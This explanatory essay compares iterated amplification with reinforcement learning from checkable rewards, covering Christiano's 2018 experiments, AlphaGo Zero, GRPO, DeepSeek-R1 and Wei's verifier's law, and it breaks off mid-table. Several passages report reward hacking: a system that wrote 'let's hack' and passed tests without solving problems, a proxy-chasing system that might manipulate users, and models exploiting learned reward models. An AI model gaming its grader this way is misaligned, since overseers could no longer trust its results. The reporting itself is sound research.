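# Checkable rewards, hard-to-judge tasks and the gains of reasoning models: what became of the case for iterated amplification

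## What was iterated amplification meant to do?

Iterated amplification is a method for training artificial intelligence (AI) on tasks whose results people cannot judge. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed it, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) set it out formally and reported the first experiments. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI model answer those, and the person combines the answers into a final one. The model then learns to give that final answer directly, which makes its copies better helpers for the next, harder question.

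Iterated amplification was proposed in response to an expected limit on machine learning. Most useful tasks have no automatic score, and some can't be scored by a person either. Since then, reasoning models (language models that learn to write out long working before they answer) have made their first large gains in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. How far those gains weaken the case for amplification depends on which tasks the method was for and how much of the idea its inventors managed to test.

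### Where a training signal comes from

A training signal is the labels, demonstrations or scores from which a model learns what counts as good. In supervised learning it is a set of right answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning it is a reward for what the model tries, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised outputs less likely. The formal theory usually takes the signal as given. Christiano and Dario Amodei point out in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, that the signal has to come from somewhere and that a wrong one can produce behaviour nobody intended.

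Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by who or what can supply the training signal. When a program can supply it, they call the signal algorithmic and the job of generating it "trivial". For example, the rules of Go determine who has won a game, and a few lines of code can check that a list of numbers is in order. Other tasks have a human signal. No program can score whether a car drives "well" (the quotation marks are theirs), but a person can demonstrate by driving, or watch and judge, just as a person can label photographs.

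Other tasks are "beyond human scale", and the paper's example is designing a public transit system. Nobody can understand a whole city well enough to demonstrate a good design or judge one by looking at it. A planner could build the system and see how it performs, but each data point would take about ten years. Economic policy, research at the scientific frontier and the security of a large computer network are also in this category. The researchers knew of no general way to get a training signal for these tasks, and they meant iterated amplification to provide one.

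The usual way around the problem is to use a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with the real goal. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The two may well improve together at first, but a system that pursues high ratings hard enough may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate its users into giving them. The authors therefore wanted both to extend machine learning to tasks it could not handle and to avoid training powerful systems to pursue goals that are only nearly right.

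The algorithmic kind of signal has since become more important than the word "trivial" suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as refining a model with objectively checkable criteria, such as the correctness of a mathematical proof. A program can check the work and grant the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this automatic checking among the reasons why reinforcement learning became central to reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The working that a reasoning model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought.

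Even a score computed by a program can be a proxy for doing the task well. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe a documented case in which an AI system looked for weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems.

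The research problem of supervising AI on hard-to-judge tasks is now called scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike explains that AI progress lets models do harder tasks without raising the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate. Iterated amplification is one answer to this problem, and it works by giving the person who supervises help.

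### The loop, step by step

The 2018 paper calls the person H, for human, and the model in training X. One turn of the loop goes like this.

1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion.
3. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion, and so on for a fixed number of rounds.
4. H decides on a final answer in the light of the subanswers.
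5. X trains on the pair of original question and final answer, and so learns to predict what H and the copies produced together.

OpenAI illustrates the splitting with network security. A person asked to defend a collection of servers and routers could consider attacks on the servers, then attacks on the routers, then how the two might interact. These tasks can be split further until each is small enough for anyone with the training to do, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

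At the start X answers at random, so it is no use to H. But H can answer some questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into parts that X can handle, and X learns from the results. The team of H and copies of X stays a little ahead of X alone, and X keeps improving by learning to match it. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of people, each passing parts of the work to others. Nobody has to assemble that team, because each round of training needs only one layer of splitting. The finished model need not split questions at all, and may have learned a quite different way to reach the same answers.

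The first half of the loop is amplification, in which a person with helpers does better than the helper alone. The second half is distillation, a general term for training a student model to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher. Unusually, the teacher here consists of a person and copies of the student.

H divides the labour and also has to define a good answer, through the choice of subquestions and the weighing of replies, because nothing outside the loop does so. In Christiano and colleagues' transit example, H splits the comparison of two designs into comparing their usefulness, comparing their costs and searching each for risks. Each part splits again. Estimating the cost of construction, for instance, involves finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. Someone must then make value judgments about how to trade money now against money later and which risks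 are acceptable. The hope is that X learns these judgments along with the skill.

That hope explains why the scheme appealed to people who worry about AI safety. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, her summary of Christiano's idea, Ajeya Cotra describes a trade-off. A model that closely imitates people is unlikely to do anything alarming, but it will not do much better than they do. A model that pursues a reward for outcomes can surpass people, but the reward may be a poor proxy for what they want. Amplification was meant to avoid this trade-off. In Cotra's example, a human assistant directs several copies of a model. One finds a time for the team meeting, another orders lunch, and another balances the client's budget. With their help, the assistant makes better decisions than anyone could alone, while each copy still behaves as a human assistant would. Cotra presents the scheme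 as a template, because both distillation and amplification need procedures that preserve the person's intentions, and nobody had them yet. Christiano also wanted the resulting systems to be competitive, meaning about as capable and cheap to run as systems from ordinary reinforcement learning.

### A worked example

One of the tasks in the 2018 paper is small enough to follow by hand. A permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 64 sends each number to some number in the same range, and never sends two to the same place. Write σ²(x) for the result of applying it twice to x, σ⁵(x) for five times, and so on. X sees the whole permutation and has to state σᵏ(x) for values of k up to 63. H does not see the whole permutation. It can look up a single step, σ(x), and it knows two rules:

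σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

With k = 2, the second rule computes the fifth power by applying σ² twice and then σ once. Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 6, 6 to 3 and 3 to 8. To find σ⁵(1), H asks a copy of X for σ²(1) and gets 2. H then asks for σ²(2) and gets 3. Finally, H looks up σ(3) and gives the result, 8, as its answer. The question "what is σ⁵(1)?" and the answer 8 go into X's training data, and X learns to produce such answers directly from the permutation, without intermediate questions.

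X can compute squares by then because H can compute them alone with two look-ups. H can also compute cubes alone, with three look-ups, and these squares and cubes are X's first reliable training examples. Once X has learned them, H can compute powers 4 to 7 with X's help. After X learns those, H can reach powers 8 to 15, and the same process then extends to 16 to 31 and 32 to 63. H would need 63 look-ups to find σ⁶³(x) from scratch, but needs only two questions and one look-up with a model that has mastered the 31st power.

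The example also shows how errors can build up, because every level relies on two correct answers from the level below. Christiano and colleagues found that, during training, the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was on the level below. Suppose X got squares and cubes right 99 times in 100, made independent mistakes, and copied every wrong answer it was given. Accuracy would fall to 0.99² at the next level and to 0.99¹⁶, about 85 per cent, at the top. In the experiment, accuracy at the lowest level quickly became almost perfect, which kept the problem small. On a messier task, H and X may not be that reliable at any level.

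### The assumption that carries the weight

Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of X so that together they perform better than one copy. This assumption is weaker than it may seem, partly because the copies need not work together efficiently. If ten copies do only "10% better" than one, their answers are still worth learning from, and the next round starts from a higher level of performance. The copies can also work one after another, so the task need not be one that can be done in parallel. And they have no career interests or departmental rivalries, which removes much of what makes human organisations hard to run.

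The shortest-path task, where the model must find the distance between two points in a network, shows how modest H's help can be. To find the best first step, H gets a suggestion from X and a second candidate, which is either another of X's suggestions or a randomly picked neighbouring point. H checks that both really are neighbours, asks X how far each is from the goal, and keeps the nearer. This often changes nothing, but it occasionally improves on the answer X would have given alone, which is enough.

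For real tasks, the paper's evidence is an analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals, so teams of copies should be able to as well. This is reasonable up to a point, but organisations usually learn eventually whether the product sold or the bridge stood, while in amplification H has to recognise a better answer without such feedback. The full ambition also requires far more than a slight improvement in one round. According to Cotra, some people, given enough time, memory and similarly able assistants, would have to be capable of eventually solving any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve.

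### The 2018 experiment

The experiment tested whether the training loop would be stable, since a model that learns from a teacher built out of its own copies might keep learning from its own errors. Christiano and colleagues chose five small algorithmic tasks and used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the person. They made the tasks harder as the model improved, raising the problem size from 8 to 64.

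| Task | What the model must answer | How H splits the question | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k steps? | Two jumps of half the length, plus one step if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Look up the definition, evaluate the two variables in it, combine them | 6,000 |
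| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

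The numbers of queries are low because a second model, H′, learned to imitate how H chooses the next subquestion and combines the answers. H′ then replaced H and generated nearly all of X's training data. H′ needed few examples because learning to split a question is much easier than learning to answer it.

The researchers also trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning on the true answers, which took tens of millions of labelled examples. Amplification reached comparable performance with between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H and, at worst, a modest slowdown. X still needed as much data, but the loop generated the examples that an expert would otherwise have had to label. Producing one answer meant calling X and H′ between three and ten times each, and X trained on each answer about ten times, so producing the data took roughly as much computation as learning from it.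 Amplification therefore used about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning.

So the loop was stable and needed little expert effort. But all five tasks had answers that a program could check, because the experiment needed true answers for comparison. OpenAI says "we pretend we don't know" the tasks' direct solutions. By the paper's own classification, then, all five tasks had an algorithmic signal and did not need amplification. The goal was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it.

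Christiano and colleagues write that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a model could learn to imitate such messy decompositions. The splitting rules in the table are exact, so adding the two sums gives the right answer, but no such rule combines the cost, usefulness and risks of a transit system. Christiano and colleagues also had a ready-made set of practice questions that covered every subquestion H might ask, whereas a designer working on a real problem would have to construct one. They left the test on tasks beyond human scale to future work.

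### The same loop with a winner

Amplification took its structure from programs that play board games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, October 2017) announced a DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing against itself. After three days, the program beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It combined a neural network, which quickly estimates where to play and who is winning, with a search that explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. The search uses the network's estimates to choose better moves than the network would alone. The network then trains to predict those moves, which improves the search, and the cycle repeats.

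Christiano published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) the next day. He read the search as the amplification and the training of the network as the distillation, and suggested keeping the cycle while replacing the search with something like a person who breaks down questions. (He also had the program playing games out to the end to see who wins. Silver and Hassabis say that it does without such playouts and relies on the network's judgement of positions.)

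Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber had arrived at the same cycle independently of the work on Go and named it expert iteration. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), they call the search the expert and the network the apprentice, and they test the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. An apprentice trained to imitate a plain search played about as well as the search itself, winning 87 of 162 games against it. After one turn of the cycle, with that apprentice guiding it, the search beat the plain version in 97 per cent of games, whereas doubling the plain search's effort gave a win rate of only 56 per cent.

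Anthony and colleagues also say that the speed of learning depends on how far the expert outperforms the apprentice and how closely the new apprentice then matches the expert. The same holds for amplification, so a 10 per cent advantage does not guarantee improvement. If imitation loses a tenth of the team's performance each time, each round multiplies performance by 1.10 × 0.90, or 0.99, and the system slowly gets worse.

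What amplification leaves out is the score. In AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi, the place of the score is visible in the formula for training. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, adjust the network to minimise

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

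Here p is the network's list of move probabilities and π is the list produced by the search, so the middle term rewards agreement with the search. This is distillation, and amplification has a counterpart to it. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. In the first term, v is the network's forecast of the result and z is the actual result under the rules of the game (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). Amplification has no counterpart to z. The search also depends on z, because it uses v to tell good positions from bad, and v is only as good as the results it was trained on.

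The omission was deliberate. Christiano argued that a search aimed at some simple real-world goal would drift from what people want, because nobody knows how to write down a reward that captures it. He thought that a person given help and more time to think might stay closer to it. OpenAI contrasted expert iteration, which strengthens an existing signal, with amplification, which builds one from nothing.

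It has a drawback, which readers raised in the comments under Christiano's post. One noted that however confused the opinions of AlphaGo Zero's network are, one side eventually wins the game, and that keeps the program from drifting away from reality. Someone agreed in reply that there was "a real sense" in which AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than amplification and more likely to be stable, and gave this as part of the reason for running experiments. Another commenter observed that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both sides play at random. In amplification, random answers to subquestions don't help H.

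## How do reasoning models learn from answers a program can check?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method behind the first reasoning models, a language model attempts a problem several times and a program grades each attempt. Training then makes the better attempts more likely, without anyone having to demonstrate or even read a solution. The grades serve the same purpose as the result of a game of Go, and iterated amplification has no equivalent.

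### Grading by program

In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, the researcher Nathan Lambert summarises the method as a short cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and returning to the same questions. One of his examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model can write out any working, but it must put its final answer in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting. A short program finds the box and gives a reward of 1 if the answer is 77 and 0 otherwise.

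For code, the grader is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on inputs with known outputs. In Lambert's example, the model writes a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the tests check that it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Real training needs more than three tests, because a program that merely stored those three outputs would also pass. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial credit.

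Lambert's team coined the name RLVR in its work on a model called Tülu 3, after first planning to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. The change reflects a real difference, because a grader can verify some solutions without having a correct one to compare them against. The question about primes has a single right answer, but a Fibonacci function can be written in many ways, and the tests accept any that works.

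When a program can't check an answer, developers usually train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost. A grader has to weigh clarity, accuracy and completeness, with no definitive answer for comparison.

Researchers were training language models on whether their answers were right before the practice had its current name. Lambert traces it to methods such as STaR (2022) and TRICE (2023), which used known answers to encourage useful chains of thought. The early methods either did not scale as far as later ones or improved the model's mathematics and code but weakened its other abilities.

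### From grades to updates

A grade of 1 or 0 doesn't yet tell the training program how strongly to push the model. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 models, uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. If the model gives G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

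where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of the two right answers and lowers that of the six wrong ones, and the eight advantages sum to zero.

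| Right answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to penalise |

When all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero. Programmers add a small constant to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero, as in *OR Else* (2026), a paper on alternatives to GRPO's training objective. Every answer then has an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all eight answers are right, so the model learns only from problems that it sometimes solves. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6 per cent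 chance of containing a success.

Lambert points out in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, because the standard deviation is small for those questions. In the table, division triples the advantages when one answer in eight is right but only doubles them when four of the eight are.

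The advantages then enter the quantity that training tries to increase:

average over i of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Making right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely increases the average. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between two limits, so once a right answer's probability has risen far enough, raising it further doesn't increase the average. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

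Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. This is outcome supervision, in which the reward depends only on the final result. Process supervision would reward the individual steps.

PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, uses a second model to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer. This second model is usually about as large as the one being trained, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. Accurate predictions are also hard to make for long chains of thought, because the model being trained may later abandon what it has just written. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average reward of the group.

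### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 and reported that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. The model learned to correct its mistakes, try another approach when one failed, and "break down tricky steps into simpler ones". Its accuracy rose both with more training and with more time to think before answering.

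OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its earlier general-purpose model, on tests with definite answers. These included AIME, a 15-question competition for strong US high-school mathematicians; Codeforces programming contests; and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On AIME, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o to 74.4 per cent for o1, though the main text gives GPT-4o's score as 12 per cent. OpenAI did not explain how it graded answers during training, but Lambert counts o1 and R1 as the first models to use RLVR successfully.

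### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek gave far more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes two models. The researchers trained one of them, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned only to predict text. They did not first train it to imitate worked solutions, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it could discover.

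R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for putting the working and the final answer each between markers. The content of the working did not affect the reward. DeepSeek's data for training on reasoning included 26,000 mathematics questions, for which a program compared the final answer with a reference answer. The data also included competition programming problems and bug fixes, with tests to run, and multiple-choice science questions. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were too difficult to check, so even the mathematics training covered only questions that end in a number, an expression or an equation.

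At each training step, R1-Zero learned from 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. On the hardest of five levels in another set of mathematics problems, it rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. Answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000, excluding the cost of the base model.

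R1-Zero's working was often hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and trained it in stages:

1. The model imitated a few thousand examples of readable working.
2. It went through reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. DeepSeek sampled many answers from the result, kept the correct ones, and built a set of about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others for the base model to imitate.
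4. A last round of reinforcement learning combined checkable rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, solved at first attempt | 9.3% | 74.4% | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,673 | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond, solved at first attempt | 50.6% | 77.3% | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |

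The figures for GPT-4o and o1 come from OpenAI and the rest come from DeepSeek, so small differences between the two groups mean little. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model built from the same base as R1, is a useful comparison but was not R1's starting point. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the checkable reward.

### What DeepSeek decided against

DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks. It had found that the model learned to exploit them during long training, and retraining them would have required more computation and complicated the process. The paper shows this exploitation with the helpfulness reward model, whose reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round.

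DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps but gave it up, for reasons that bear on any scheme for splitting up work. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step. Models were unreliable at judging whether an intermediate step was correct, and people could not judge enough of them. The model being trained can also exploit a learned judge of steps, as it can any other reward model. DeepSeek found such judges useful for choosing among finished answers or guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

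DeepSeek also abandoned an experiment inspired by DeepMind's game-playing programs, whose training loop resembles amplification's. DeepSeek had its model break answers into parts, searched over possible continuations using a second model's estimates of how promising each one was, and trained both models on the answers found. But there are vastly more ways to continue a text than a game of chess. Limiting the search left it stuck on poor solutions, and it was hard to train the second model well enough to guide the search. Guo and colleagues say that these failures in their own experiments do not prove that the methods cannot work.

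The method that worked was simpler than either. In the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute its success to hard questions, "a reliable verifier" and enough computation, applied to a base model that already had the potential.

### What has replaced these recipes

Both recipes are now out of date. R1 was widely copied at first, and one researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* thought almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 might have drawn on it. Lambert's *Lecture 5* covers the changes up to April 2026.

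Some changes fix weaknesses in the arithmetic. Developers now often test problems in advance and keep those that the model solves between about 20 and 80 per cent of the time. Training for the open model Olmo 3 discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, and samples more problems to replace them. Other developers calculate the spread of rewards over a whole batch, so that a few very easy or very hard questions don't dominate. Dr. GRPO removes a bias that could favour longer answers. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit to leave more room for unusual answers. CISPO changes what is clipped so that tokens with large updates still contribute to learning.

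The larger change is in the tasks that models train on. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 was combining reasoning with tool use, and the open models of early 2026 were aimed at long tasks with many actions. Training now mixes program checks with learned rewards and rubrics (lists of written criteria). Lambert says a clean division between checkable and subjective rewards is useful for teaching but "in practice rare".

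Distillation has also become more important. For MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, the Chinese company Xiaomi trained a specialist model for each of several fields and used them to teach a single student model. The student wrote its own answers and the teachers supplied a signal for every token, which gave it much more information than one grade at the end. The student matched the best teacher in each field.

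### Why a cheap check matters

RLVR needs an enormous number of grades. Consider an illustrative run with 512 problems in each step, 16 answers to each problem, and 1,000 steps:

512 × 16 × 1,000 = 8,192,000 gradings

If a program takes 0.01 seconds to grade an answer, grading all of them takes 81,920 seconds, or a little under a day on one processor. If an expert takes ten minutes per answer, the grading takes about 1.37 million hours, or some 680 working years at 2,000 hours a year. A team of 1,000 experts would need about eight months, but training would have to pause at each step while they graded, because the answers in each step come from a model that has learned from the previous steps.

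The example is close to real practice. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in all. If experts paid $50 an hour had spent ten minutes judging each answer, the judging would have cost about $44 million, over 200 times DeepSeek's figure for the computation.

DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because tests on real software projects take a long time to run. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real programming issues, R1 solved 49.2 per cent, compared with 42.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. R1's rating on short contest problems, where tests run quickly, rose far more. A lack of training data also held back the engineering result, but both limits make it harder for a developer to produce graded attempts.

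Instead of asking experts for eight million grades, a developer would collect a smaller number and train a reward model on them, and would then have to deal with reward hacking. Amplification also reduces the expert time needed, because a model learns to imitate the expert. Christiano and colleagues needed at most 24,000 queries in their experiments, which would take two working years at ten minutes each. They expected realistic tasks to need many more, but the cost of expert time does not by itself rule out amplification. It is harder to tell whether the imitation stays accurate when a model produces nearly all of the training signal.

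### Wei's "verifier's law"

The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a general claim about the importance of checking in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only seconds to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, are about as hard to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do. For example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

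Wei's law makes success in training AI on a task "proportional" to how easily someone or something can check the solutions. He expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** many solutions can be checked at once.
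- **Low noise:** the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

A mathematics problem with an answer key meets the first four. It fails the last, because an answer is either right or wrong, but Wei says averaging over many attempts gives a graded score. Christiano and colleagues' transit system example fails the first, because people disagree about what a good system is, and it also fails on speed.

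Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he says, a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few cases that could count against the law. "Proportional" is also loose, because he offers no way to measure either quantity. The five conditions are more useful because they separate different reasons why a task may be hard to train on. For example, faster computers help with speed and scale but don't resolve disagreement over what counts as good.

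He also points out that people can make a task checkable by doing some work in advance. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but with a good set of tests anyone can check any number of programs. Similarly, an answer key lets anyone check any number of answers to a competition problem.

For example, DeepSeek collected over 7,600 programming problems from two contest websites, which do not publish their original tests. It had a model write programs that generated candidate tests. It then used correct human submissions to throw out faulty tests, and kept those that caught mistakes in incorrect submissions. Building this fast grader therefore depended on solutions that people had already written and judged.

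People can prepare an answer key only if somebody has already found the answer, so answer keys don't help with problems nobody can solve. Tests sometimes can. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. A program can measure any proposed arrangement even if nobody knows the best one, and Google's AlphaEvolve has made progress on this kind of problem by generating and scoring many candidates. So a task may be beyond human ability and still be checkable, if people can state exactly what counts as success.

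### The two loops compared

In amplification, the model learns from a stronger system made up of a person and several copies of the model. In RLVR, the stronger system is many attempts by the model combined with a grader. If the model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, sixteen independent attempts will include at least one success 88 per cent of the time (1 − (7/8)¹⁶ ≈ 0.88), and the grader can pick it out. Training can then pass on to the model some of this large advantage over a single attempt.

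The advantage disappears when there is no grader, so this stronger system can't answer a new question whose answer nobody can check, whereas a person with helpers can at least try. The closest substitute for a grader is to take the most common answer from several attempts, which raised R1-Zero's score on AIME from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent.

A reasoning model also becomes stronger by writing more before it answers. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano suggested that calling a model many times to "think longer" could serve as the amplification step. Reasoning models do something similar in a single long text, and they may split a problem into parts as they go, but no person chooses the parts. Training reinforces a way of splitting problems if it tends to lead to right answers, whether or not anyone could follow it.

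RLVR also differs from amplification in reinforcing the model's reasoning along with its answer, whereas amplification passes on only the team's final answer. A model trained with RLVR therefore keeps the slow process and gets better at it, which is why R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training.

Distillation in amplification's sense appears elsewhere in DeepSeek's recipe. In the third stage of R1's training, the base model learned to imitate answers that a stronger process had produced and filtered. This is expert iteration with a grader, rather than the result of a game, judging the answers, although the student still imitated the working. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on the same 800,000 examples. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on AIME after this training, while a model of the same size scored 47.0 per cent after its own long run of reinforcement learning.

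Amplification and RLVR differ most in who decides what is good. In amplification, the person decides throughout. In RLVR, a program checks the end result, and people use their judgement only beforehand, when they choose the problems and write the answer key or the tests. That is enough for the sum of the primes below 20, but for a transit system, people would have to build all the decisions about money, risk and convenience into the grader before training began.

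RLVR has the outside check that amplification lacks. With a sound answer key, a wrong answer earns no reward, however many attempts agree on it. Both methods need problems of suitable difficulty. In amplification, the person creates easier problems by splitting hard ones, whereas in RLVR the developer has to find problems the model can already solve some of the time.

The two loops can also be combined. Christiano and colleagues trained their model by imitation, but they suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the person and the copies, then training the model to maximise it. The assisted person would then do the grader's job in a loop much like DeepSeek's, on tasks where nobody can write a program to check the answers.

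## Did the checkable reward cause the gains?

The checkable reward partly caused the gains, though the answer depends on what the reward is supposed to have done. It may have taught models new skills, or it may have made skills they already had more reliable. It may also have helped mainly because grading took few resources. Researchers have tested these possibilities by replacing the grader with a worse one or removing it, and by giving models without such training many more attempts.

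### Where the early gains fell

Almost a year after OpenAI introduced o1, the research group Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their conventional counterparts on a range of benchmarks. The reasoning models scored far higher on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition but barely higher on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI had also reportedly found minimal gains in personal writing and editing. One would expect this pattern if the checkable reward caused the gains.

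Other results fit this explanation less well. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. On AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a conventional model that probably had more training compute. Reasoning models hardly improved on GeoBench, where the task is to guess the latitude and longitude at which a photograph was taken, even though a program can easily score a guess by its distance from the right spot. Epoch AI suggests that weak handling of images may be the bottleneck, and that developers had probably put less work into this task than into mathematics.

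That last suggestion points to a serious confound, because tasks that are easy to grade also attract more data, money and attention. Developers can assemble large sets of problems with known answers, people find success in mathematics impressive, and good code is worth a lot of money. Benchmarks also include more of these tasks, so a count across benchmarks favours the tasks on which reasoning models do best. A large gain in mathematics could therefore come from the grader, the extra problems or the extra spending. Researchers can't separate these causes by comparing mathematics with fiction, but they can by training the same model on the same problems for the same length of time with different graders.

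### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared different rules for giving rewards while keeping the training method fixed. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
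|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
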